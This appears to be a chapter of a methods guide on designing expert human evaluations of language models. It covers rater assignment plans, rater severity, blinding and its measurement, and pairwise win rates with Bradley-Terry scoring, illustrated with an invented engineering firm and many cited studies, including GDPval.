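### Ways to divide the answers

The simplest plan is for everyone to score everything.

| Raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 engineers | Questions 1–30 | Questions 1–30 |

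When every engineer scores every output, a strict engineer lowers both models' averages equally. A small panel can score everything. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, each of three specialists scored all 120 responses. The firm can't have every engineer do that, and might be tempted to halve the work by having each group of engineers score only one model's outputs.

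| Raters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers 1–6 | Questions 1–30 | – |
| Engineers 7–12 | – | Questions 1–30 |

This plan is easy to organise, and no engineer has to read two answers to the same question. But the comparison between models is fair only if the two groups are equally strict. A Latin square takes no more time and avoids that problem by having the groups swap models halfway.

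| Raters | Questions 1–15 | Questions 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers 1–6 | Model A | Model B |
| Engineers 7–12 | Model B | Model A |

The firm could instead split the questions and keep the two answers to each question together. This suits groups formed by specialty.

| Raters | Structural questions | Drainage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Structural engineers | Models A and B | – |
| Drainage engineers | – | Models A and B |

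The comparison between models is fair here because each group of experts scores both models, but scores can't be compared fairly across topics. Lower scores on drainage answers could mean that the models are worse at drainage or that drainage engineers are stricter.

### How a strict group can reverse the result

Suppose model B is truly better than model A. Engineers 1–6 would give model B's answers an average rating of 3.9 and model A's an average of 3.6. Engineers 7–12 rate half a point lower, so they would give the same answers averages of 3.4 and 3.1, respectively.

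| Plan | Model A's average | Model B's average | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per group | 3.6 | 3.9 − 0.5 = 3.4 | A ahead by 0.2 |
| Latin square | (3.6 + 3.1)/2 = 3.35 | (3.9 + 3.4)/2 = 3.65 | B ahead by 0.3 |

If each group rates only one model, the worse model gets the higher average. Adding more questions would not help, because the strict group would be just as strict on those. The engineers within each group might also agree perfectly, so high agreement would not rule out this error. In the Latin square, the strict group's severity lowers both models' averages by 0.25, so the difference between them stays the same.

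Dividing the engineers at random reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If engineers' severity had a standard deviation of half a point, two random groups of six would differ enough to hide or reverse B's lead about 15% of the time. Putting senior engineers in one group and juniors in the other would be riskier, since the seniors may well be stricter.

A shared set of answers can also help correct the scores when one group is stricter than the other. Suppose the firm has already given each group one model, and now asks all twelve engineers to score the same six extra answers. Engineers 1–6 average 3.7 on these and engineers 7–12 average 3.2, so the firm adds 0.5 to all of the stricter group's scores. Model B rises from 3.4 to 3.9. But the correction is an estimate, and with the noise variance of 0.4 from the earlier examples, it would be uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, which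 is as large as B's real lead. Statistical models can make such adjustments more carefully, but it is better to have each group score both models from the start.

Even trained professionals often differ in severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the Google study in which professional translators marked errors, each rater got about the same amount of output from each system, yet raters' average scores differed from the mean by up to 20% for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. Some of that variation may come from the texts, since *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) points out that raters can differ because some got harder passages. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that crowdworkers' strictness or leniency affected scores more than real differences in quality between dialogues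 did, even though raters tended to rank the dialogues similarly.

### Keeping both answers with the same engineer

A Latin square cancels a rater's severity only if the rater is equally severe on all questions. Suppose that engineers 7–12 are a full point stricter only on questions 1–15, where they hold strong views, and that they score model B on those questions and model A on the rest. B's average falls to (2.9 + 3.9)/2 = 3.4, while A keeps its 3.6, so the worse model again scores higher. If the same engineers had scored both answers to each question, B would have led by 0.3 whichever questions they were strict about.

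Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with real ratings. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators rating each output. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often repeating a study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time.

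Having the same translator rate all versions of a document made rankings far more stable than assigning outputs without any rule, and roughly doubled the stability measure for English–German. Giving each translator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. A stable ranking is one that a repeat of the evaluation would roughly reproduce, and it can still be wrong. But using the same translator for all versions made rankings more stable by removing a known source of error, so the result is good evidence for having the same expert rate all answers to a question.

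The firm can do this and still link its engineers to each other by giving them all the same three questions. It divides the other 27 into nine sets of three and gives each engineer three sets. Engineers score both models' answers to each of their questions.

| Engineers | Sets for the first | Sets for the second | Sets for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
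| 7, 8, 9 | 1, 5, 9 | 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

Four engineers read each set, and any two sets have exactly one engineer in common. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. Including the three questions that all twelve engineers share, each engineer scores 24 answers, which takes six hours instead of the fifteen needed to score everything. Their scores on the shared questions show how closely all twelve agree.

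Each row of the table covers all nine sets once. If the firm fills each row with engineers of a single grade, from graduates up to partners, every question gets a reader from each grade, and seniority can't favour either model. Filling each row with a single specialty doesn't work when a question needs specialist knowledge. The firm would then have to leave the drainage questions, for example, to its drainage engineers.

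Four readers per answer may be more than the firm needs. With the total number of ratings fixed, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings from one rating each on many documents than from two ratings each on half as many. This suggests writing more questions and using fewer readers for each. However, a single reader's score is an unreliable measure of any one answer. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used ratings of counselling conversations from two training programmes that gave each conversation one main rater. Where two experts had scored the same conversation, they chose exactly the same score only 42% to 47% of the time. A firm can accept this much disagreement if it only wants to choose a model, but it needs a second reader if it also wants to know which answers are dangerous.

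Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all raters equal shares, so that no one rater's habits dominate the result. Their evidence is mixed, since equal shares gave more stable rankings for English–German but less stable ones for English–Chinese. Equal shares are probably still the safer choice for a panel of twelve, and they keep the fastest engineer from scoring far more answers than the others.

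### Order, fatigue and repeated questions

An engineer's standards can drift over six hours of checking. If tired engineers become harsher by 0.02 points with each answer, and all of them read their twelve answers from model A before the twelve from model B, B's average will be 0.24 points too low relative to A's, which cancels most of B's lead. In the neuromyelitis study, each specialist received the responses in a different random order, which spreads such drift across the models. Splitting the work into short sittings would reduce the drift itself. The 21 laypeople who rated radiology reports took a median of about an hour, which seems a sensible limit for one sitting.

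Reading two answers to the same question creates a different order effect. An engineer who has looked up a clause to check the first answer will check the second faster and perhaps more strictly. A poor first answer can also make a mediocre second one look good. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking* avoided this by never showing a rater two versions of the same essay, whereas in *RAVEL* one person scored all nine models' texts for a given instruction.

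Having different experts read each model's answer gives a better estimate of how good each answer is by itself, but a firm choosing between two models gains more by having the same engineer apply the same standard to both. For each question, two of the four engineers should read model A's answer first and the other two should read model B's first. Chiang and Lee note that people who have already done a task are likely to rate differently the next time, so a later round with the same questions would not be an exact repeat.

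### Training raters without telling them what to think

Some differences between raters are misunderstandings. One of Chiang and Lee's teachers disagreed with a grammar score because she didn't count punctuation mistakes as grammar. A calibration session, in which raters score a few practice answers and discuss them, can clear up such misunderstandings in minutes. The specialists in the neuromyelitis study got a training session and a manual with examples, and were then told not to discuss the answers while rating. But brief training can't give raters a skill they lack. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers distinguished GPT-3's writing from people's no better than chance, and that none of three short kinds of training raised their accuracy above 55%.

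Training can also raise agreement for the wrong reason. The experts in Narayanan's dataset scored the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first scores. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of them had presumably noticed real mistakes, but others may have just moved their scores towards their colleagues', and it's impossible to tell from the scores which happened.

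In the first section's example, reliability without a shared leaning was 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Training that removes half the noise would raise it to 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. Training that turns half the noise into a shared leaning, by teaching every expert the researchers' preferences, would raise it to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and would therefore look better if judged by reliability.

Some common quality checks favor raters who agree with others in the same way. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that its annotators were 91% accurate on average, as measured by their agreement with a second team that had more expertise and more training in the same guidelines. The RAVEL researchers had the five raters who agreed most with the others re-check all the scores in the data planned for release. An engineer who was the only one to notice a withdrawn standard would do badly on both checks.

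The firm can reduce the risk by using the session to settle what the words on the scale mean, with practice answers whose errors anyone can check. The organisers should not announce a "right" score for usefulness, and they should correct their answer key if an engineer shows it is wrong. A few engineers who skipped the session could also score the three shared questions. If they favour a different model from the one the trained panel favours, the panel's result may be due to the training.

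### Researchers as raters

Researchers often rate outputs themselves because they know the task and cost nothing extra. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three of the thirteen people who compared human-written papers with language-model-written ones were co-authors of the study. They weren't told who had written each paper, but they still knew the study's hypothesis. The researchers had also chosen the 15 pairs in which language-model reviewers most strongly favoured the language model's paper, so a co-author who knew this could guess what to expect.

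Raters who wrote some of the outputs have a more obvious conflict of interest. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared a model's diabetes advice with clinicians' advice, and no clinician rated their own answers. This rule is sensible, but it means that different people rate different answers. If the strictest clinician doesn't rate some of the clinicians' answers, differences in rater severity can again affect the comparison.

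Companies can also influence a study through recruitment. OpenEvidence makes one of the four systems tested in the study with 149 physicians. It also generated the surveys and emailed them to physicians sampled from a commercial database. The raters didn't know which system had produced which answer, but doctors who already liked the company may have been more willing to reply.

In the invented study, the engineers who proposed buying one of the models can help write the questions and plant the test errors, but they shouldn't score the answers. If the firm needs them to score, it should publish their scores separately so readers can see whether the result changes without them.

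## Hiding which model wrote each text

An engineer who knows that model A wrote an answer may let their opinion of model A affect the score. Blinding keeps raters from knowing which model or person produced an output. Removing the model's name is easy, but many other clues can reveal the source.

| Clue | How it reveals the model | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The file name or document properties contain the model's name, or the answer mentions the company that made it | Give each answer a new random code, and search the text for names |
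| Display order | Model A's answer always comes first | Vary the order between questions and engineers |
| Formatting | One model likes headings and bullet points, and the other writes paragraphs | Use one font and layout, and decide beforehand what else to remove |
| Length | One model usually writes twice as much | Ask both for the same length, or accept the clue |
| Speed | One model answers at once, and the other takes a minute | Collect all the answers first and show them finished |
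| The organisers | Someone who knows the source tidies one model's answers more carefully, or drops a hint | Have a script or an outsider prepare the files, and keep the list of codes locked away until scoring ends |

The codes need to change from answer to answer. If the firm called the models "1" and "2" on all thirty questions, the engineers could still form a view of each model without knowing its name, and after three good answers from "1" they might expect a fourth.

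Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models*, dealt with several of these clues at once. They gave working adults two pieces of feedback on their answers to a business case, one by a business-school instructor and one by ChatGPT. Both followed the same word limits, the order varied at random from question to question, and nobody told the participants which was which. The 74 people who gave complete ratings found the two about equally persuasive and useful. The raters were the test-takers, not experts in teaching. Vocabulary remained a possible clue, since some participants complained about the technical terms in ChatGPT's feedback.

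Some rating tasks make the source hard to hide. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) had 87 raters, nearly all graduate students, compare abstracts written by Google's Gemini with the published ones and score the reliability of Gemini's versions from 1 to 5. The average was 3.3, which the researchers considered acceptable. The raters had to know which abstract was the published one to score the other against it, so the study could not be fully blind.

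In *SurveyWeave* (2026), three co-authors rated literature surveys that they knew their own system had written. All 25 of their ratings were 3 or higher. The paper sensibly treats these ratings as a check on usefulness rather than an unbiased estimate.

### Which model, or whether a machine

The firm needs to hide which model wrote each answer, but not that a model wrote it. All sixty answers come from models, and the engineers can be told this. If knowing it makes them rate more harshly, the effect should be equal for both models.

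If the firm adds answers by its own engineers for comparison, it also has to hide whether a person or a model wrote each answer. This is probably harder than hiding which model wrote it, because raters may recognise a colleague's typing errors or favourite phrases.

Nearly all the evidence on labels concerns whether a text is labeled as written by a person or a machine. None of the experiments below swapped one model's name for another's, so the firm can't use them to estimate how much a well-known brand affects ratings.

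### What a label does to ratings

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took thirty of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain version of the story in the same thirty styles. Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no labels, true labels or swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

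| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Language models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-written. This is a Cohen's *h* of 0.28, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference between two percentages and 0.5 a medium one. Because this comparison is of true labels with swapped ones, it combines the effects of both. Compared with no labels, true labels reduced how often people chose GPT-4's passage by 7.5 points, which was enough to eliminate its lead.

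The language models reacted much more strongly, with a gap of 34.3 points, so a study that uses a model as an extra judge should hide the source from it too. The label for human authorship also named Queneau, so some people may have deferred to a famous author. The researchers found the same pattern with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only on the language models.

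Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the author label had no reliable effect on ratings. They recruited 300 Americans online, and each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story appeared under a human writer's name, under Claude's name or with no author. They excluded 46 people who had forgotten the label or failed a comprehension question. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The label explained between 0.6% and 1.2% of the variation in the four rated qualities, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

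Labels could still have an effect, because the study was too small to detect one of the size it observed. It was large enough to detect an effect that explained about 4% of the variation. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about −0.2 to 0.6 points for the human label's advantage over the AI label. So the true effect could be zero or twice model B's lead of 0.3 in the last section's example.

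The results of the two fiction studies may therefore be consistent. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice 0.28 standard deviations more reliable with a human label than with an AI label. An effect of that size would fall well within Todasco and Cesare's interval.

The designs could also explain some of the difference. Haverals and Martin's raters saw two labels side by side and had to choose, so a label could decide the choice when they had no strong preference. Todasco and Cesare's participants saw one label or none, and 43 of the 300 couldn't correctly remember what they had seen. Averaging can also obscure differences between readers. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while readers who liked AI showed little or no such difference.

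The effect of a label also seems to depend on the type of text and the criterion. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people rate the supposed author of a text before and after learning that AI had written some of it. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness and competence fell, most sharply for social and personal writing. In the medical-advice study, the label affected ratings of empathy and reliability but not of comprehensibility. This suggests that a label would bias the firm's correctness scores more than its fluency scores.

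Results may also be mixed because of who takes part. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) notes that many earlier experiments relied on volunteers, who may react differently from the wider public. In its own experiment, which used a probability sample of British adults, an AI label made an article seem less accurate.

### Whether specialists react to labels

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists for *LLM or Human?*, whereas neither fiction study set out to test literary experts. The 69 participants had a background in machine learning, and most had or were working towards a doctorate. They read summaries of machine-learning papers written by a person, by a small language model, or by a person and then edited by the model. Half the participants were told the source of each summary, and the other half had to guess it.

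Ratings were higher among people who knew the source, whatever the source was. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human-written summaries was 0.78 among those who knew and 0.38 among those who guessed. For summaries written entirely by the model, the averages were 0.54 and 0.51. The researchers conclude that disclosure itself builds trust, but their evidence for this is weak. They tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether the two groups differed. The guessing group also had an extra task that may have made them suspicious. They often commented on signs of machine writing, while people who knew the source wrote more about the evidence in the summary.

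Studies that randomly varied the label give clearer results. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated summaries 3.48 on average when they believed another psychiatrist had written them, and 3.07 when they believed AI had. That gap of 0.41 is nearly two-thirds of the 0.65 gap between correct and incorrect summaries. For treatment recommendations, the label made a difference of 0.29 and correctness a difference of 1.57, so the psychiatrists relied much more on content than they did when rating summaries.

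*Do as AI say* found that radiologists also rated advice lower when it carried an AI label. The label lowered their ratings about half as much as inaccurate advice did. It had no significant effect on ratings by physicians who weren't radiologists. But in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice higher when it carried an AI label. All the advice in that study was correct.

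In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) had sixty master's students in translation edit and then score two Chinese translations of an English passage, one by a professional and one by GPT-4. Half the students saw true labels and half saw swapped ones, so each translation carried each label equally often. The translations averaged 13.67 out of 15 with the human label and 12.35 with the AI label, a difference of an average of 0.44 points on each of the three five-point questions. The paper reports an effect of 0.65 standard deviations, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.9. The students also made 18% more changes to a translation when they thought AI had produced it, so the label apparently affected how hard they looked for faults.

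The psychiatrists, radiologists and students all favoured the human label, but the physicians in the later X-ray study favoured the AI label. Because the direction of the bias varies, the firm can't let its engineers see the source and then subtract a standard correction.

### Recognising a model by its style

Raters can sometimes identify the source from the text alone. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), participants saw sixty articles, half written by people and half by language models, with matching titles. Five people who often used ChatGPT for writing identified the machine-written articles very accurately without training, while people without that experience did little better than chance.

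Subject knowledge seems to help less. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. Experienced reviewers of surgical research also struggled to tell the two apart.

An engineer who uses model A every day is probably the most likely to recognise its style and to have an opinion of it. In GDPval, its test of models on professional tasks, OpenAI acknowledged that models can have a recognisable style.

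### Asking raters to guess

The firm can check its blinding by asking the engineers to guess which model wrote an answer, with "don't know" as an option. It should ask only after they have submitted all their scores, because people who expect to guess may start reading for clues, as Akpinar's participants did.

A common way to summarise the guesses is Bang's blinding index, which medical researchers developed in 2004 for clinical trials:

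index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if correct and incorrect guesses are equal in number. Suppose each of the twelve engineers looks again at five of model A's answers, which gives sixty guesses. If 33 are correct, 12 are incorrect and 15 are "don't know", the index is (33 − 12)/60 = 0.35.

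Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as rough upper limits for successful blinding, and advise readers to pay more attention to the confidence interval than to any cutoff. The firm's 0.35 exceeds both limits, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.55 if all sixty guesses are independent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because an engineer who recognises model A once will tend to recognise it again.

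For comparison, they calculated the index for a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether AI or a sonographer had made the initial interpretation. The index was only 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers' work.

Leaving out the "don't know" answers would raise the firm's index to 21/45, or 0.47, but counting them all as ignorance isn't quite right either. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* notes that some people say "don't know" out of caution, so Bang's index gives most weight to definite guesses.

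The firm also needs an index for model B. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that people who can't tell the difference will choose each option equally often. If the engineers expect most answers to come from the better-known model A, they will often identify A's answers correctly without recognising them.

| Situation | Guesses about A's answers | Guesses about B's answers | Index for A | Index for B |
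|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers recognise the models | 33 "A", 12 "B", 15 unsure | 12 "A", 33 "B", 15 unsure | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Engineers tend to guess "A" | 33 "A", 12 "B", 15 unsure | 33 "A", 12 "B", 15 unsure | 0.35 | −0.35 |

In the second situation, the guesses are the same whichever model wrote the answer, so the blinding has worked even though the index for model A looks bad.

Even two high indices don't prove that style revealed the source, because a better text can itself prompt a correct guess. Suppose the engineers believe model A is stronger, see 60 pairs of answers and always guess that A wrote the better one. If A wrote the better answer in 42 pairs, they will make 42 correct guesses and 18 incorrect ones, for an index of 0.40. They formed their opinion of each answer before they guessed, so the guess can't have biased it.

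Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. They asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies to letters in a newspaper advice column without telling them whether an expert or GPT-4 had written each reply. The raters guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. But they gave replies they believed were by an expert an average of 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for those they believed were by AI. GPT-4's replies actually scored slightly higher than the expert replies, at 3.46 compared with 3.21, although that difference could be due to chance.

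The researchers interpret the gap between 3.75 and 2.93 as a bias towards experts. But the clinicians may also have liked some replies better and assumed that an expert wrote them. Their ratings and guesses don't show whether the preference or the guess came first. An experiment that assigns labels at random can test for the bias, because the quality of the text then has no influence on the label.

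The firm has too few engineers for such an experiment, but it can ask them to explain each guess. "It always ends with a summary" suggests a guess based on style, while "it got the load factor right" suggests one based on quality. But people don't always know what led them to a guess. One of Akpinar's participants thought that unnecessarily complicated phrases in a human-written summary had probably come from a language model.

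### Removing the style

If style reveals the source of a text, the firm could edit out the signs. Franke Föyen's team removed bullet points and other typical signs of AI writing, and the clinicians guessed the source no better than chance. No group saw the unedited versions, though, so the clinicians might have done equally badly without the edits.

The main objection is that style is part of what the engineers are judging. A table of load cases can be much easier to use than a paragraph with the same numbers, and turning the table into a paragraph would penalise the model for using the better format. A strict word limit tests how well a model writes to that limit, but the firm may not use the model that way. Having a third model rewrite every answer in a uniform style is even riskier, because it could drop a unit or correct a mistake without the engineers knowing.

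How much the firm removes from the answers should depend on what the engineers are judging. It can delete company names and stock greetings from every answer, since nobody needs them. It should keep headings, tables and length when engineers judge fluency or usefulness. When they judge correctness, a plain-text version loses little as long as it keeps every number and citation.

The firm could also measure how much formatting matters. It already has four engineers for most questions, two who read model A's answer first and two who read model B's first. In each pair, one engineer could get both answers in plain text and the other could get the originals. Each engineer would switch between versions from question to question. If model B leads on correctness in both versions, formatting can't fully explain its lead. A lead that appears only with the original formatting would suggest that the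 engineers are giving credit for presentation.

### Tools that people use interactively

Blinding is much harder when engineers use a model themselves. They see its buttons and menus, notice how fast it replies, and can ask which company made it. Someone who has used the tool before may recognise it within a minute.

Researchers can sometimes hide which model wrote each text when the task is plain conversation. Li and colleagues describe a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where a user sends a message to two anonymous models, continues the conversation if necessary and then votes for the better one. Both models reply through the same website, which hides their usual interfaces. That wouldn't work for an assistant built into a particular drawing program, because the program is part of the product. Researchers also can't hide whether a model is being used when they compare working with one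 to working without one.

The firm can still blind the people who judge the finished work. One group of engineers could use the tools to design connections, and colleagues who don't know which tool each designer used could check the results. Clinical researchers do something similar when they can't hide the treatment from patients but can hide it from the person who assesses them. The designers' expectations would still affect how they work, since someone who trusts model B may check its answers less carefully and finish sooner.

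## Comparing outputs side by side

Engineers can also make pairwise comparisons, in which they read both models' answers to a question and choose the better one without scoring either. Under the firm's reading plan, each engineer already reads both answers to twelve questions, so asking which is better adds little work.

### What the rater sees

The rater usually gets the request, any files that came with it and two unlabelled outputs, then picks the better one or, if the study allows, declares a tie. The organisers should vary which output appears on the left, as with the reading order.

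"Better" needs a definition, just as a rating does. Szymanski and colleagues asked dietitians and psychologists which answer was better overall, along with narrower questions, such as which was explained more clearly and which was more accurate under current guidelines. The same answer may not be better on every question. For the firm, "Which answer has the less serious error?" and "Which answer would take a graduate engineer further towards a finished design?" are separate comparisons with separate results.

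A rater can rank the outputs when there are more than two. Ranking four outputs yields six pairwise results in one sitting, but these are weaker evidence than six results from different people, because a rater who misreads the request may get all six wrong.

### Counting wins and ties

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, and it depends heavily on how researchers count ties. The firm's twelve engineers make 144 comparisons in total. Suppose they prefer model B in 60 and model A in 30, and call the other 54 ties.

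| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 21% | 42% |
| Wins or ties | 58% | 79% |
| Ties count as half a win | 40% | 60% |
| Ties left out | 33% | 67% |

Both models "win or tie" in more than half of the comparisons, though neither wins half of them outright. Model A's seller could truthfully say that engineers found it as good as or better than its rival in 58% of comparisons, even though it lost twice as often as it won. The last two rows are safer to use in a headline because the two models' figures add up to 100%.

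If the firm forbids ties, an engineer who sees no difference has to guess, but allowing them gives engineers the easiest way to avoid checking a calculation. Either way, the firm should publish all three counts so that readers can work out any of the four rates.

### The Bradley-Terry model

When there are more than two models, a plain win rate also depends on the opponents. A middling model looks good if raters mostly compare it with weak ones. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described the standard remedy in 1952. It gives each model a positive number, its strength *s*, and assumes that

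probability that A beats B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose the firm adds a third model, C, and collects 90 comparisons for each pair, leaving out ties.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | B wins 60, A wins 30 |
| B and C | C wins 60, B wins 30 |
| A and C | C wins 72, A wins 18 |

The best-fitting strengths are the ones that make these results most probable. A computer can find them by starting with every strength at 1 and repeatedly updating each model's strength:

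new *s*(A) = A's total wins / [90/(*s*(A) + *s*(B)) + 90/(*s*(A) + *s*(C))]

Model A has 48 wins, B has 90 and C has 132. The first round gives strengths of 0.53, 1 and 1.47, and further rounds settle on the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. These strengths fit the table exactly. B should beat A in 2/(2 + 1) of their comparisons, which is 60 of 90, and C should beat A in 4/(4 + 1), which is 72 of 90. Real results never fit this exactly, so the fitted strengths are a compromise between the results for different pairs.

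With these strengths, model B would win 67% of the time if raters compared it only with A, and 33% if they compared it only with C. Its strength would be the same in both cases, provided that enough other comparisons linked the three models. The method can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If the firm had skipped the third row of the table, the first two would still imply that C beats A 80% of the time.

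Only the ratios between strengths matter, so multiplying every strength by ten changes nothing. Public leaderboards usually report the same information as Elo ratings, where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. Doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points to its rating. If the firm sets model B at 1600, A gets 1480 and C gets 1720.

The basic formula does not account for ties. Analysts often count a tie as half a win for each side, and extended versions of the formula estimate how often ties occur.

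### GDPval

OpenAI used expert comparisons on a large scale for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on the kind of work people are paid to do. It covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

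Professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each professional needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion or recognition, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. For each task, the professional supplied a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a drawing. Reviewers checked each task five times on average.

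OpenAI recruited more professionals from the same occupations to act as graders. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders also rated each model's deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the one made by a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

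Comparing every model with the same human deliverable lets a 50% win rate stand for parity with a professional, which a comparison between two models can't show. But the deliverable is one professional's version of the task. That professional also wrote the request and so knew exactly what they wanted, which probably gave the human deliverable an advantage.

The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. (One sentence in the paper has models matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit this figure; OpenAI's launch page has "just under half".) The models didn't all work under the same conditions, so the scores reflect the set-ups as well as the models. The researchers ran Claude through its ordinary app so that it could use a new file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

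Graders didn't see model names, but according to a footnote, they may have recognised models by style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The researchers removed model names from file names but didn't change the content. Faults could also identify a model. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply files they had promised. It is hard to tell how much recognising models affected the results, because a black square is a good reason to mark a document down as well as a clue to which model made it.

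### Ties in the GDPval headline

GDPval's best-known figure counts ties in the model's favour. An appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published three months after the original results, scores the same models in three ways.

| Model | Clear wins | Wins or ties | No ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

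Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline rate rose by 32.1 points, of which 14.3 came from clear wins and 17.8 from ties. Ties rose from 3.3% of comparisons to 21.1%. Better work should produce more ties with professionals, but a more than sixfold increase may also mean that graders had become readier to call a tie. Even with ties left out, GPT-5.2 Thinking did well, winning 49.8% of comparisons and losing 29.1%.

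The gap between two models also depends on the measure. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3.2 points on wins or ties and by 10.2 on clear wins. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from GDPval's public leaderboard, charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

The Bradley-Terry formula can use the no-ties column to predict how two models would compare with each other, even though graders compared them only with people. GPT-5.2 Thinking's odds against a professional were 61.0 to 39.0, or 1.56, and GPT-5's were 37.1 to 62.9, or 0.59. The ratio of these odds is 2.65, so GPT-5.2 Thinking should beat GPT-5 in about 73% of direct comparisons. This prediction assumes that a single strength score can describe a model's work across all 44 occupations, which is doubtful when some models are better at layout and others at calculation.

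### Results since then

*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, published in April 2026, appears to contain OpenAI's most recent scores on the original measure. It lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had attributed the GPT-5.2 results to expert human judges, but the GPT-5.5 announcement does not specify who judged the outputs or report clear wins separately from ties. If ties are still common, GPT-5.5's share of outright wins could be well below 84.9%.

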